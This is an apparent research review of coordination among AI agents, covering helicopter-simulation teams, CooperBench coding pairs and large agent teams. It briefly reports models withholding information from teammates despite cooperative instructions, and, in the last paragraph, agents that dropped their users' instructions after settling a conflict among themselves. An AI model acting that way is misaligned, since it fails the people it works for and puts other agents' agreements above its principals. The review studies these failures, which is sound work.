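CToM depends heavily on its simulated user, which supplies both the feedback and the replies that the agent learns to predict. This user compares each program with a complete specification and points out the most important error it can find. Many real users can't read code and might say "ok" to a program that counts refunds. An agent trained on their replies could correctly predict that "ok" and still submit the wrong program.

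Simulated users also tend to be too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users, which were more cooperative and gave more details at once. The researchers warn that these results may not extend to coding.

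Training an assistant with a simulated user can also fail to help real users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained one assistant with a language model told to play a user, much as in CToM. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51 per cent of the time. For an assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages, the figure was 58 per cent. On a separate test built from real conversations, the choice of simulator made no significant difference in maths and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem. Zeng and colleagues call a study with people their most important next step.

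### Requirements the user has not thought of

A question helps only if the user can answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines this condition for software tasks. CToM's simulated user has the whole specification from the start, but a real shop owner may not think about refunds until she sees a customer with a negative total.

The freelance jobs behind SWE-Clar suggest that requirements often emerge gradually. Of the requirements that real clients added after their first request, about 69 per cent on average came in the first quarter of the conversation and the rest came later. The messages don't show whether clients had these requirements in mind all along.

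In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained assistants for users who don't yet know what they want. Their simulated user might ask for a "unique tone" but not be able to describe it. Seeing an overly emotional draft can help it realise that it wants something personal but restrained. In these tests, telling a Llama model to help users discover what they wanted made it ask questions they couldn't answer, and it uncovered fewer of their wishes than it did without that instruction. A Qwen model given the same instructions offered concrete options and did as well or better. A coding agent could likewise show the shop owner her totals with and without refunds.

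Kim and colleagues also tested their method with 75 people who were writing stories, poems or essays. Of those who used the trained assistant, 84 per cent rated the interaction at least eight out of ten, compared with 80 per cent of those who used the original model. With about 25 people in each group, that is a difference of one person. Participants finished faster with the trained assistant, but some found its options overwhelming.

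## Simulated helicopter teams: what happens when a member does not report a change of plan

Members of a scattered team may see little of each other, whereas a coding agent's user sees each draft and can object to it. A team member who changes plans without telling the others can leave them waiting for something that will never happen. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) lists nine breakdowns in companies of simulated attack helicopters and describes a program designed to prevent them.

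The helicopters flew in a commercial simulator for military training, and a separate program piloted each one. In a typical mission, the commander gives a company of up to eight helicopters its orders at the home base. The company flies to a holding point, where most of the helicopters wait while one or two scouts inspect the position from which the company will attack. When the scouts report, the others join them, shoot at the enemy from hiding and fly home together.

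At first, the developers wrote a message into the plan wherever they expected the pilots to need one, such as the scout's report. This was enough for two or three pilots on simple missions. In exercises in 1995 and 1996, with more pilots and harder missions, the companies' teamwork began to fail in ways nobody had foreseen.

### Nine failures

In two cases, a pilot did not tell its teammates something important. A commander broke off a battle and flew home without telling its company that the fight was over, leaving the others at the battle position. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle that the company had met on the way but did not report this, so its teammates still thought the vehicle was a threat and planned a long detour.

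A third pilot finished processing its orders before its teammates did and set off for the battle position without them. It knew it was ready but had not checked whether they were. The company needed to exchange messages to agree on when to start.

Two commanders did send a message, but members of their companies missed it. One gave instructions while some members were busy with other tasks, and those members then could not work out what to do. Interference blocked the other's first message because two companies were accidentally using the same radio channels, and its company waited indefinitely. Neither commander knew that its message had been missed. If companies had confirmed the messages they received, a missing confirmation would have revealed the problem.

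In the other four cases, nobody was in a position to send the message that would have helped:

- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the company waited for its report. The scout could no longer send one, so the others had to notice the crash.
- A scout was the only helicopter to reach the holding point. It inspected the battle position anyway, then waited for a company that no longer existed.
- The orders failed to name a scout. Everyone waited at the holding point for a report that was nobody's job, and no one pointed out the gap.
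- A whole company ran out of ammunition. Each pilot knew about its own supply, but they did not combine this knowledge and conclude that the mission was over.

The developers first tried adding a special rule for each failure. But they could discover a failure only after it happened, and rules about scouts and holding points were little use for other kinds of missions.

### Why a shared goal needs a duty to report

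A theory of teamwork from a few years earlier offered a more general solution. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes two drivers, one leading the other home until the follower knows the way. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. Nothing in this agreement stops the leader from speeding off if he realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, because his goal has become impossible. The follower can also pull over to enjoy the scenery once he recognises the road, because his goal has been achieved.

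The arrangement is fragile even if neither of these things happens. If the follower pulls over because his car has broken down, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way and drive on. A follower who foresees this may be afraid to stop, even if the leader would have waited.

To rule this out, Levesque and colleagues define a joint commitment. The members must mutually believe that they have not yet achieved the goal and that they all want to. A mutual belief is one that everyone holds, that everyone believes everyone holds, and so on. If a member privately comes to believe that the goal is achieved, impossible, or irrelevant because the reason for it has gone, it stops pursuing the goal and takes on a new one of making that belief mutual. Cohen and Levesque (1991) developed the theory further in *Teamwork*. A team has a joint intention when it is jointly committed to an action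 and its members mutually believe that they are carrying it out.

Each driver can now keep going without wondering what the other is doing, because the other must tell him if he is wasting his time. A lifter in MOVERS-WORLD had no such duty and could abandon an agreed job while the operator waited.

Mutual belief is hard to reach over an unreliable radio. A pilot who sends a message needs confirmation that it arrived, the pilot who confirms can't be sure that the confirmation arrived, and another message leaves the first pilot with the same doubt. However, teams may not need mutual belief to act together. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) gives an example of joint behaviour without it and proposes a weaker condition called action-stamped common belief.

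### How STEAM builds in the duty

Tambe's program, STEAM (a Shell for TEAMwork), consists of 283 rules about teamwork in general, none of them specific to helicopters. The mission's designer marks which plans belong to the whole company (attacking the enemy), which to a smaller group, and which to one pilot (hiding behind a hill). Each pilot keeps its own record of what the team mutually believes.

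To start a team plan, the leader announces it and the others confirm one after another. Nobody begins until everyone has confirmed, and the leader repeats the announcement if the replies don't come in time. This stops a pilot from setting off early and shows when the company has missed a message.

A pilot can end a team plan only by changing the team's record. When a pilot comes to believe something that would end the plan and is not yet in the record, it first broadcasts this to the team. The commander therefore has to announce that the battle is over before flying home, and a pilot that destroys a vehicle has to say that the detour is unnecessary. STEAM also adds to the broadcast any details the team needs for its next plan. For example, a pilot that sees enemy tanks announces that the company must abandon its route, and gives the tanks' position and direction so the others can avoid them.

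The designer specifies how a plan depends on its members, for cases when nobody can send the missing message. Waiting at the holding point requires both a scout and a company to wait for it. If the orders name no scout, the pilots can work out that the plan will fail, and another group takes over the scouting. An attack can continue as long as one pilot is able to fight, so the company gives up only when every pilot has reported being unable to fight.

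According to Tambe, STEAM deals with all nine failures, though it cannot always save the mission. After the crash into the hillside, the company had no suitable replacement, so its best option was to go home instead of waiting forever.

### When a message is worth sending

A company has many team plans, and announcing the start and end of each one would overload the radio and might reveal the company's position to the enemy. The theory requires mutual belief, but teammates can reach it without a message. For example, if they can all see that they have arrived, a pilot doesn't need to tell them.

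Let *B* be the benefit of ending a plan together and *C*<sub>c</sub> the cost of a message. A pilot that speaks can expect *B* − *C*<sub>c</sub>, assuming that the message gets through. If it stays silent, there is a probability τ that its teammates don't know, in which case the team pays a penalty *C*<sub>mt</sub> for ending the plan at different times. Silence is therefore worth *B* − τ*C*<sub>mt</sub> on average, and the pilot should speak if:

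τ*C*<sub>mt</sub> > *C*<sub>c</sub>

STEAM itself uses only the values "low", "medium" and "high". The table applies the rule with invented numbers.

| Situation | τ | *C*<sub>mt</sub> | τ*C*<sub>mt</sub> | *C*<sub>c</sub> | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached a waypoint in clear weather | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | Stay silent |
| Reached a waypoint in poor visibility | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 1 | Speak |
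| Seen enemy tanks in clear weather | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 1 | Speak |
| Seen the tanks while the enemy may be listening | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 8 | Stay silent |

The first three decisions match what Tambe's pilots did. The rule weighs likelihood against harm, like the threshold for a phone assistant's offers. STEAM uses a similar rule for starting a plan, based on the probability that the team is not yet committed and the harm that starting without that commitment would cause.

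Sometimes a pilot isn't sure that the plan is over. A distant tank may or may not threaten the route, and a false alarm would disrupt the whole company. If δ is the probability that the threat is real and *C*<sub>n</sub> the cost of a false alarm, the pilot should call off the plan only if:

δτ*C*<sub>mt</sub> > *C*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − δ)*C*<sub>n</sub>

Suppose δ is 0.2, τ is 0.5, *C*<sub>mt</sub> is 100, *C*<sub>c</sub> is 1 and *C*<sub>n</sub> is 20. The left side is 10 and the right side is 17, so the pilot should not tell everyone to abandon the route. STEAM lets the pilot send a milder message instead, which warns of a possible threat without ending the plan.

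The rule depends on an accurate estimate of τ. STEAM assumes that whatever one pilot can see, teammates in the same place can see too. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes three helicopters that were supposed to stop at a waypoint, where two attackers would land while a scout flew on. One attacker missed the waypoint because its sensor failed, and it kept flying beside the scout towards the enemy. Under STEAM's assumption, a pilot that had seen the waypoint in clear weather would have had no reason to mention it.

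### Cautious, balanced and reckless teams

Tambe compared companies of four pilots in six conditions, such as poor visibility or a higher penalty for sending messages. The "balanced" team followed STEAM's rule, the "cautious" team always communicated, and the "reckless" team communicated only when the penalty for a mistake was high.

The balanced team completed its mission in all six conditions. It sent fewer messages when the penalty for sending them rose, and more when visibility was poor. The cautious team also succeeded every time, but it sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even in normal conditions, because it left out a message that contained information the others probably didn't have, though leaving it out would do only moderate harm. When Tambe let all the pilots hear messages meant for the commander, this team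 reached the battle position but left members stranded there.

The number of messages also limited team size. When all the pilots ran on one workstation, a cautious company of more than six could not keep up with the simulation.

In a second kind of mission, armed helicopters escorted others carrying troops. A reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team sent, but sending so few became a problem when the troop carriers arrived late at the meeting point. These tests cover few scenarios, but they suggest that the balanced team's extra messages were a precaution it did not always need.

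Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, later compared STEAM's rule with a calculation of whether sending a particular message would improve the team's expected result. They found that STEAM tends to send unnecessary messages in many kinds of setting. However, the full calculation has to consider every possible sequence of events and observations, so the computation can grow exponentially with the mission's length, while STEAM needs only one comparison. They also found that messages make no difference when every member can see the whole situation, since they all have the same information, or when no member can observe anything, since they have nothing to report.

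STEAM's rules transferred to other teams. The escort missions used all 283 rules without any new ones for coordination. A team of simulated football players used 110, because the players were too poor at recognising what their teammates were doing to use the rest.

### Working out a team's plans by overhearing it

An observer can try to infer what a team is doing instead of waiting for reports. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Overseer, a program that read the messages a team of programs exchanged over a computer network and estimated which plan each member was carrying out. The team's 11 to 20 members, including eight helicopter pilots and a route planner, had to evacuate civilians in a simulation. The programs ran on computers across the United States, and in trial runs the operators sometimes had to phone each other frantically to find out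 whether everything was working.

A team of 11 normally exchanged about 100 messages in a run. If every member had also reported each plan it started or finished, the total would have been about 2,000. Overseer used only the 100, or roughly one message for every 20 changes of plan.

It already had a list of the team's possible plans, their usual order and who took part in each. A message that a plan had started or ended settled the matter for the sender. Between messages, Overseer estimated progress from the average length of each plan:

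probability that a plan has ended after time *t* = 1 − exp(−*t*/average length)

If a flight lasts 60 seconds on average, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will end within a minute. This estimate is rough, since actual flights took between 15 seconds and almost two minutes. When Overseer tracked each member separately using such estimates, it was right less than 4 per cent of the time.

The main improvement came from assuming that teammates start each stage of their plan together. If one transport pilot announces that it has begun landing, Overseer infers that the other transport pilots have too, and that their escorts have begun to protect them. This assumption also rules out most combinations of plans. If 11 members could each be on any of 40 plans, there would be 40¹¹ combinations, but only 40 if they all had to be on the same plan.

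Overseer also learned when to expect a message, by recording which changes of plan the team announced in an earlier run. Suppose at least one pilot always announces the end of the flight. If a minute passes without an announcement, the chance that the flight has ended is zero instead of 63 per cent. Overseer only needs to predict that one of the pilots will speak, not which one.

With all three methods, Overseer was right 84 per cent of the time on average over ten runs, and between 72 and 97 per cent in individual runs. Five people new to the task, given the same messages and unlimited time, averaged about 60 per cent on three of these runs. One of the researchers, who knew the runs well, did worse than Overseer in two of them and much better in the third. Hiding a tenth of the messages from Overseer reduced its accuracy by less than 8 per cent in two runs and by slightly more than 10 per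 cent in another.

Predicting messages helped less in two runs in which more members crashed or stopped responding. Overseer had learned from successful runs, so it did not predict the messages that a team sends when something goes wrong. Its fastest method also could not represent two members of a group following different plans, as happens when one changes its plan without telling the other. Extra checks could detect many such cases.

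### When watching can replace a message

Overseer made the 2,000 status reports unnecessary, but it depended on the 100 messages that the pilots sent each other. It could draw inferences from silence because it could rely on the pilots to announce certain changes. In a team with no duty to announce them, silence after a minute would mean very little.

Teammates can also watch what the others do. When the attacker with the broken sensor flew past the waypoint, none of the pilots noticed a problem, because nobody had sent a message about one. People watching the simulation quickly saw that something was wrong because one attacker had landed and the other had not, and they didn't need to know the new plan to see this.

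Kaminka and Tambe turned this into a method in which each pilot infers its teammates' plans from their movements and compares those plans with its own. They proved that, under certain conditions, a team can detect every disagreement without false alarms, even if its members watch only a few key teammates and sometimes misjudge their plans. The method is useful when the radio has failed. In another run, a scout found the enemy and called the attackers forward, but one never received the message and stayed behind indefinitely. It could have noticed the change of plan by watching the other attacker leave.

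Watching teammates works only if a change of plan becomes visible early enough for others to respond. A landing is easy to see, but a commander's decision to end a battle may not be visible until the commander flies away and leaves its company exposed. Some messages also contain facts that movement doesn't reveal. The waiting pilots might guess from a scout's flight that it has found the enemy, but they need its report to learn exactly where the enemy is.

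## CooperBench: coding agents that misjudge each other's plans

Tambe's pilots needed a duty to report changes of plan because their teammates often had no other way to find out, but a report only helps if the teammate uses it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents related jobs and let them exchange messages. Among the failures the researchers read closely, the largest group was of cases where one agent had clearly stated its plan and the other worked as if it had not.

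### Two features in one program

CooperBench, released in January 2026, contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start with identical copies of a library's code, and each has to add one feature. Each agent gets a description of its own feature but can't see its partner's description or copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message arrives before the recipient's next action. Each agent can take up to 100 actions.

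Software then merges the two sets of changes. If the agents have changed the same part of a file in different ways, the result is a merge conflict, because the software has no basis for choosing which version to keep. CooperBench first tries an ordinary merge with Git, the standard tool for this, then tries keeping both agents' lines, and finally has a small language model clean up trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged code, which the agents never get to run, passes the tests for both features.

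The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. The researchers wrote a combined solution for each group of features to make sure the features could work together. In 77.3 per cent of tasks, however, the separate solutions to the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other are likely to write conflicting code.

For comparison, the researchers also gave both features to a single agent. The coordination gap is the drop from this agent's success rate to the pair's.

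### Two agents do worse than one

Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, which Khatua and colleagues describe as roughly half the rate of one agent implementing both features. The loss is slightly smaller in their counts for each model, which the table gives as percentages of the 652 tasks.

| Model | One agent | Pair | Share of successes lost |
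|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct 30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 27% |

Each member of a pair had only one feature to write, so a heavier workload can't explain the loss. Skill at coding did not prevent the loss, since MiniMax did much better alone than either Qwen model but lost the largest share of its successes when working in pairs.

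The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that easy tasks leave agents more effort to spare for coordination. On the hardest tasks, a single agent seldom succeeds, so a pair's success rate can't be much lower.

The researchers also tested larger teams on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. These tasks must have been fairly easy, since pairs did far better on them than on the full benchmark. If each extra agent brought another feature, some fall would be expected, because more features had to work. For example, if each feature had an 82.8 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them worked would be 68.6 per cent for two features, 57 per cent for three and 47 per cent for four. The actual fall was steeper, which is consistent with each extra partner also making coordination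 harder.

Newer models have the same difficulty in a different setting. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests how teams of two to four agents, using models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, plan physical tasks. Coordination became harder as the teams grew. A single planner with every agent's observations did better than agents that each had only their own, and letting the agents exchange messages made up only part of the difference.

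### Agreeing where to edit but not what to build

The agents in CooperBench used up to a fifth of their actions to send messages, which were divided about equally among plans, questions and updates. Khatua and colleagues ran the tasks again without messaging to measure its effect. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but it did not significantly change the success rate of any model.

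Some of the benefit of messages disappeared because CooperBench repairs merge conflicts. With an ordinary merge alone, pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded in 20.4 per cent of tasks with messages and 13.9 per cent without. After the other two merging methods resolved some of the conflicts, the rate was 27.9 per cent with or without messages. Messages would probably be more useful in a project without such repairs.

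Pairs that made early, specific plans had fewer conflicts. When an agent stated a plan in its first message, 29.4 per cent of pairs had a conflict, compared with 51.5 per cent of other pairs. The difference was significant at seven of eight levels of difficulty, so easier tasks alone do not explain it. But the researchers did not randomly assign pairs to plan first, and those that did may have been better coordinated in other ways. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned more line numbers (32.6 on average, compared with 22.5) and asked fewer questions for each plan they sent. Khatua and colleagues see questions as a sign that a pair is already having trouble.

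If an agent shares only line numbers, its partner knows where the agent will edit but not what it will write there. Their code can then merge cleanly and still not work together.

In one task, both agents had to add an option to a function that groups a list by some property, such as users by city. The first agent's option, `case_sensitive`, decides whether "CA" and "ca" are separate groups, and should be off by default. The second agent's option lists the groups in reverse order. Both options belong in the same few lines at the top of the function, so the agents' edits were bound to conflict if each simply added its own.

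They noticed this and exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines to edit and where to insert code. To avoid a conflict, the second agent put both options into its own copy. It then reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. The first agent had said the option should match an existing filter, where it is off. But the two never confirmed the value, and the first agent did not object to the report. The task failed. According to Khatua and colleagues, one message stating the correct default would have prevented the failure.

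Each agent could predict where its partner would make changes, which was enough to keep their edits from overlapping. To write code that worked with the partner's, it also needed to predict what those changes would be.

### What went wrong in 50 failed runs

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each one a main cause. They attributed 42 per cent to failures of expectation, 32 per cent to failures of commitment and 26 per cent to failures of communication.

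In a failure of expectation, one agent clearly says what it is doing, but the other acts as if nobody were doing that work. In the paper's example, agent A announced that it would change the file `prompts.py` and call a function that agent B was writing. B said exactly where in the file it would insert the list that this function needed. A then wrote its code as if B's would not be there, and the merge failed.

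In another run, an agent was adding a pattern that matches a type of identifier written in curly braces. It warned its partner that adding the same pattern would cause a conflict. The partner received the warning and replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's pattern. The merged code kept the partner's version, which lacked the braces, and the tests failed.

A duty to report plans would not have prevented these failures, because the agents had already reported their plans. The agent that failed had its partner's plan in its own record of the conversation but did not act on it. This differs from the failures of the helicopter pilots and of the cook who decides to make pickles without telling her helper.

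This could happen in two ways. The agent might be able to say what its partner will do but not take it into account while writing code, like the language models that predicted their opponent's move in rock-paper-scissors and then played badly. Or it might never have worked out what the message meant for the code. Khatua and colleagues inferred the cause from what the agents wrote and did. Stopping an agent halfway and asking what its partner's copy of the code now contains would help separate the two explanations, as the questions in EnactToM did for agents in a simulated house.

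CooperBench suggests that training may contribute to the problem. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent that can't see its partner's copy has to rely on such claims. The experiment did not test this hypothesis.

In a failure of commitment, an agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 that would run before the rest of a function, and later reported that it had done so. Its partner relied on this, but the merged code did not contain the check. Requiring agents to report changes of plan would help if the agent had knowingly dropped the check, but not if it wrongly believed it had added it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the relevant lines into their messages, so that a partner can compare them with its own code.

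In a failure of communication, the agents don't exchange the information they need. In one case, an agent described a conflict between two approaches and asked which its partner preferred. The partner never answered, and both continued with assumptions that might be incompatible. The first agent was right to ask, but it had no plan for what to do if it got no reply. A worker in MOVERS-WORLD would have called again when its waiting time ran out.

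With only 50 runs, each percentage could be off by 12 to 14 points, so the order of the three causes is uncertain. Deciding which cause a failure belongs to also takes judgement. The partner that never answered may not have noticed the question, or may have read it without realizing that the other agent was waiting.

A few successful pairs avoided these problems by making their agreements specific. Some divided a file into blocks of lines and assigned each block to one agent. In others, one agent offered two complete plans for who would do what, so its partner only had to choose one and had much less to predict. These agreements were rare, even though the agents' instructions were to share their approach early and give exact line numbers.

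### Splitting a puzzle between two agents

Unlike the agents in a pair, CooperBench's single agent had both descriptions and did not have to merge its code with anyone else's. Part of the gap could therefore come from merging rather than from how the paired agents dealt with each other. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on puzzles that need no merging.

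They used 32 kinds of puzzle that a single agent can usually solve, such as finding a path through a grid. In the control condition, one agent gets all the information and has one chance to revise its answer. In the paired condition, two copies of the same model get half the information each, and neither half is enough to find the answer. They can exchange messages up to 50 times before giving a joint answer, which a program scores from 0 to 1. The collaboration tax is:

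tax = average score of one agent with both halves − average score of the pair

A model that scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 in a pair loses 0.3, a third of its solo score. In principle, a pair can do as well as one agent, because the agents could tell each other everything they know.

This comparison extends an earlier experiment by Davidson and colleagues. As Sun and colleagues recount, *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) compared one model that had a whole maze with two copies of that model that each had half. Letting a stronger model begin the conversation recovered most of the performance lost by splitting the maze.

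Sun and colleagues tested 11 models. Splitting the information between agents lowered every model's score, most on spatial puzzles, less on questions about relationships and least on constraint puzzles. The weakest models lost about half their score, and stronger models lost less. Splitting the information is therefore enough to cause a gap, even when one agent could solve the puzzle and there is no code to merge. The size of the gap in CooperBench may still depend partly on merging.

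The failed conversations tended to go wrong in four ways. In a maze, for example, an agent might invent an open square in its partner's half, fail to ask about a square it needs to know about, propose a route without first combining the two halves, or accept its partner's route without tracing it. Most failed conversations had at least two of these faults.

Adding an instruction against each fault recovered 38 per cent of the lost performance on average, with a margin of error of 14 points. Better prompts helped much less in CooperBench. One reason may be that a puzzle's facts stay the same throughout the conversation, so an agent can collect them all before solving it, whereas a partner's code keeps changing after the partner has described it.

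The two studies also seem to disagree about questions. Successful pairs asked more of them in the puzzles, while CooperBench pairs without conflicts asked fewer. In a puzzle, an agent has to get facts that only its partner has. In CooperBench, it already has what it needs to write its own feature but doesn't know its partner's plan, which the partner can state without being asked.

### Agents that withhold information

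Agents might also fail because they don't help each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this in a game where agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. They start with 100 pieces of information divided among them, and each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each. A public list shows who holds what. An agent can request any piece, and the holder keeps a copy if it sends one. The instructions tell all the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

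The best strategy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit each task once it is complete. A task takes two rounds this way, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete about 200 tasks (10 × 2 × 10). A program that followed this strategy completed 204.

OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent of this optimum, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 79 per cent. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time:

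| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

When software answered every request, o3 came close to the optimum, which shows that it could ask for information and complete tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 did no better than before. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld or delayed information although they gained nothing by it. Models that did badly also gave explicit reasons for withholding in their private reasoning, though Yadav and colleagues note that a model may write such reasoning to justify a choice rather than to make it.

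The result for o3-mini is harder to explain by withholding. The model did much worse with automated requests than when it made its own, and in the ordinary game the number of truthful replies was 95 per cent of the number of requests. Automation probably produced far more requests, so o3-mini may have done worse partly because it had trouble handling them all. Withholding is a more plausible explanation for GPT-5-mini, whose figure in the ordinary game was 45 per cent.

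Withholding might explain some of the unanswered questions in CooperBench, but not the failures of expectation, because in those cases the partner had already shared its plan. CooperBench also gives agents less reason to withhold anything, since both fail if the merged code doesn't work.

The distinction affects which remedy will help. In the game, a small bonus for sending information improved the performance of models that had withheld it, and step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of models that struggled to carry out the strategy. Neither remedy would necessarily help an agent that receives a plan but doesn't use it.

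### Giving the pair a leader

In May 2026, CooperBench published a rerun of the tasks with GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding software. The rerun compared a single agent and a plain pair with a structured team, in which one of two agents leads. Each agent in the team writes one feature, and the two share a task list and a scratchpad. The lead then combines the features and tests the result before submitting it.

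| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pair | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Structured team | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

A plain pair of GPT-5.5 agents succeeded about 8 per cent less often than a single agent, compared with 42 per cent less often for GPT-5 in January. But the agents in the rerun also used different software and could fetch each other's code through Git, so they no longer had to rely on each other's descriptions of what they had written.

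This access led both agents to submit identical code in 32 per cent of pairs. CooperBench describes this as a failure in which they copy from each other until only one feature is left. That can't always have happened, because pairs passed 51 per cent of tasks and only 13 per cent of pairs had different versions that merged cleanly. After a conflict, the rerun tested only the first agent's code, so many pairs must have passed because one agent's copy already contained both features.

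The structured team had conflicts in 79 per cent of tasks, compared with 56 per cent for the plain pair, but it did better because the lead resolved them. The lead worked for about two minutes after the other member had finished, which is why the team was slowest. The team also depended on the lead. In 87 per cent of its failures, the combined code was too broken for any tests to run.

The shared notes seem to have been essential. On samples of the benchmark, the full team passed 31 of 50 tasks, but only 20 of 48 without the task list and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. Both reduced teams did worse than a single agent normally does. The full team also followed a protocol in which the lead reminded the other member to mark tasks as done. Removing it made no clear difference on the full benchmark, where the team passed 62 per cent without it.

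An agent can check a task list to see what its partner is working on, and a lead that combines the code can read what the partner wrote. The agents therefore need to predict less about each other than the helpers in simulated kitchens, which had to anticipate their partner's action to choose a useful one themselves. So the structured team's success doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better at modelling a partner.

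### Faulty tests and rules that agents write themselves

Some failures on CooperBench are caused by flaws in the benchmark. *Relic* (Du, Zhang et al., 2026) found problems in 183 of the 652 tasks. In some, the tests require something the description doesn't mention. For example, one description names an option `compress`, while the tests call it `compression`. On the remaining tasks, a single GPT-5.5 agent passed 66.3 per cent, a plain pair 59.1 per cent and the structured team (without the protocol) 74.4 per cent. These rates are higher than on the full benchmark, but the ranking is the same.

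Du and colleagues also tested their own system, Relic, in which two agents work together with neither in charge. When a problem keeps recurring, an agent can propose a rule, such as requiring a review of any change that affects the other's code. If the rule passes a check and is approved, software helps enforce it. Both agents must also agree on one combined version before submitting it.

On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent succeeded on 26, a pair without Relic on 13, and a pair using Relic on 28. So pairing fairly recent agents without Relic could still halve the number of successes. Relic removed this loss on these tasks, but the pair's two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance.

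Relic's advantage over the structured team is less certain. Relic passed 79.1 per cent of the tasks that remained after the audit, but the researchers did the audit while running Relic, and it had failed 123 of the tasks they removed. Of the 616 tasks for which Relic had a result before any removals, it passed 63.0 per cent and the structured team passed 63.5 per cent. The two systems also used different models.

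Relic and the structured team both make sure someone combines the features before the final test. The agents in January's experiment had no chance to do this, so a wrong belief about the partner's code could go uncorrected until the end. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes catching such problems earlier by having agents declare which parts of the code they intend to change, so that software can decide whether their plans are compatible. The paper describes a planned test on 30 pairs of CooperBench features.

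### A thousand agents and one theorem

Much larger teams can work together when the job has a suitable structure. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 Anthropic agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They used Lean, a programming language whose software verifies each step of a proof.

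One agent led and the other 999 helped. The lead was told to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. Each agent had its own workspace, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, much as the structured team in CooperBench used its task list and scratchpad.

The run repeated work from September. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced the first complete proof of this kind in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts at that proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Moving them to a platform called Prove2Me solved the problem. The platform kept a shared graph of which statements depended on which others, and agents could query it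 for unproved statements that were ready to work on.

The November team worked without this platform or a researcher to direct it. It used a third as many output tokens as the September team, and its proof was a seventh as long. But it started with advantages, including a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the September proof, so better teamwork can't explain all the savings.

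Proofs in Lean also avoid the difficulty that the agents failed to overcome with the `case_sensitive` option. A formal statement specifies exactly what a helper has to prove, and another agent can use the result without knowing how the helper will prove it. If a helper claims to have finished a proof but hasn't, Lean's check detects it. By contrast, two agents adding features to the same function have to settle such details between themselves.

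Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with well-defined requests and results. They have more trouble treating each other as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

Newer models may be better at this too. According to *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Anthropic's research, Claude Mythos 5 coordinated much better than earlier models. In one experiment, several Mythos agents had conflicting instructions for the same codebase. They eventually realised that the other agents weren't hostile and held a contest to see whose application performed best. The losers gave up control of the code, abandoning their users' instructions.
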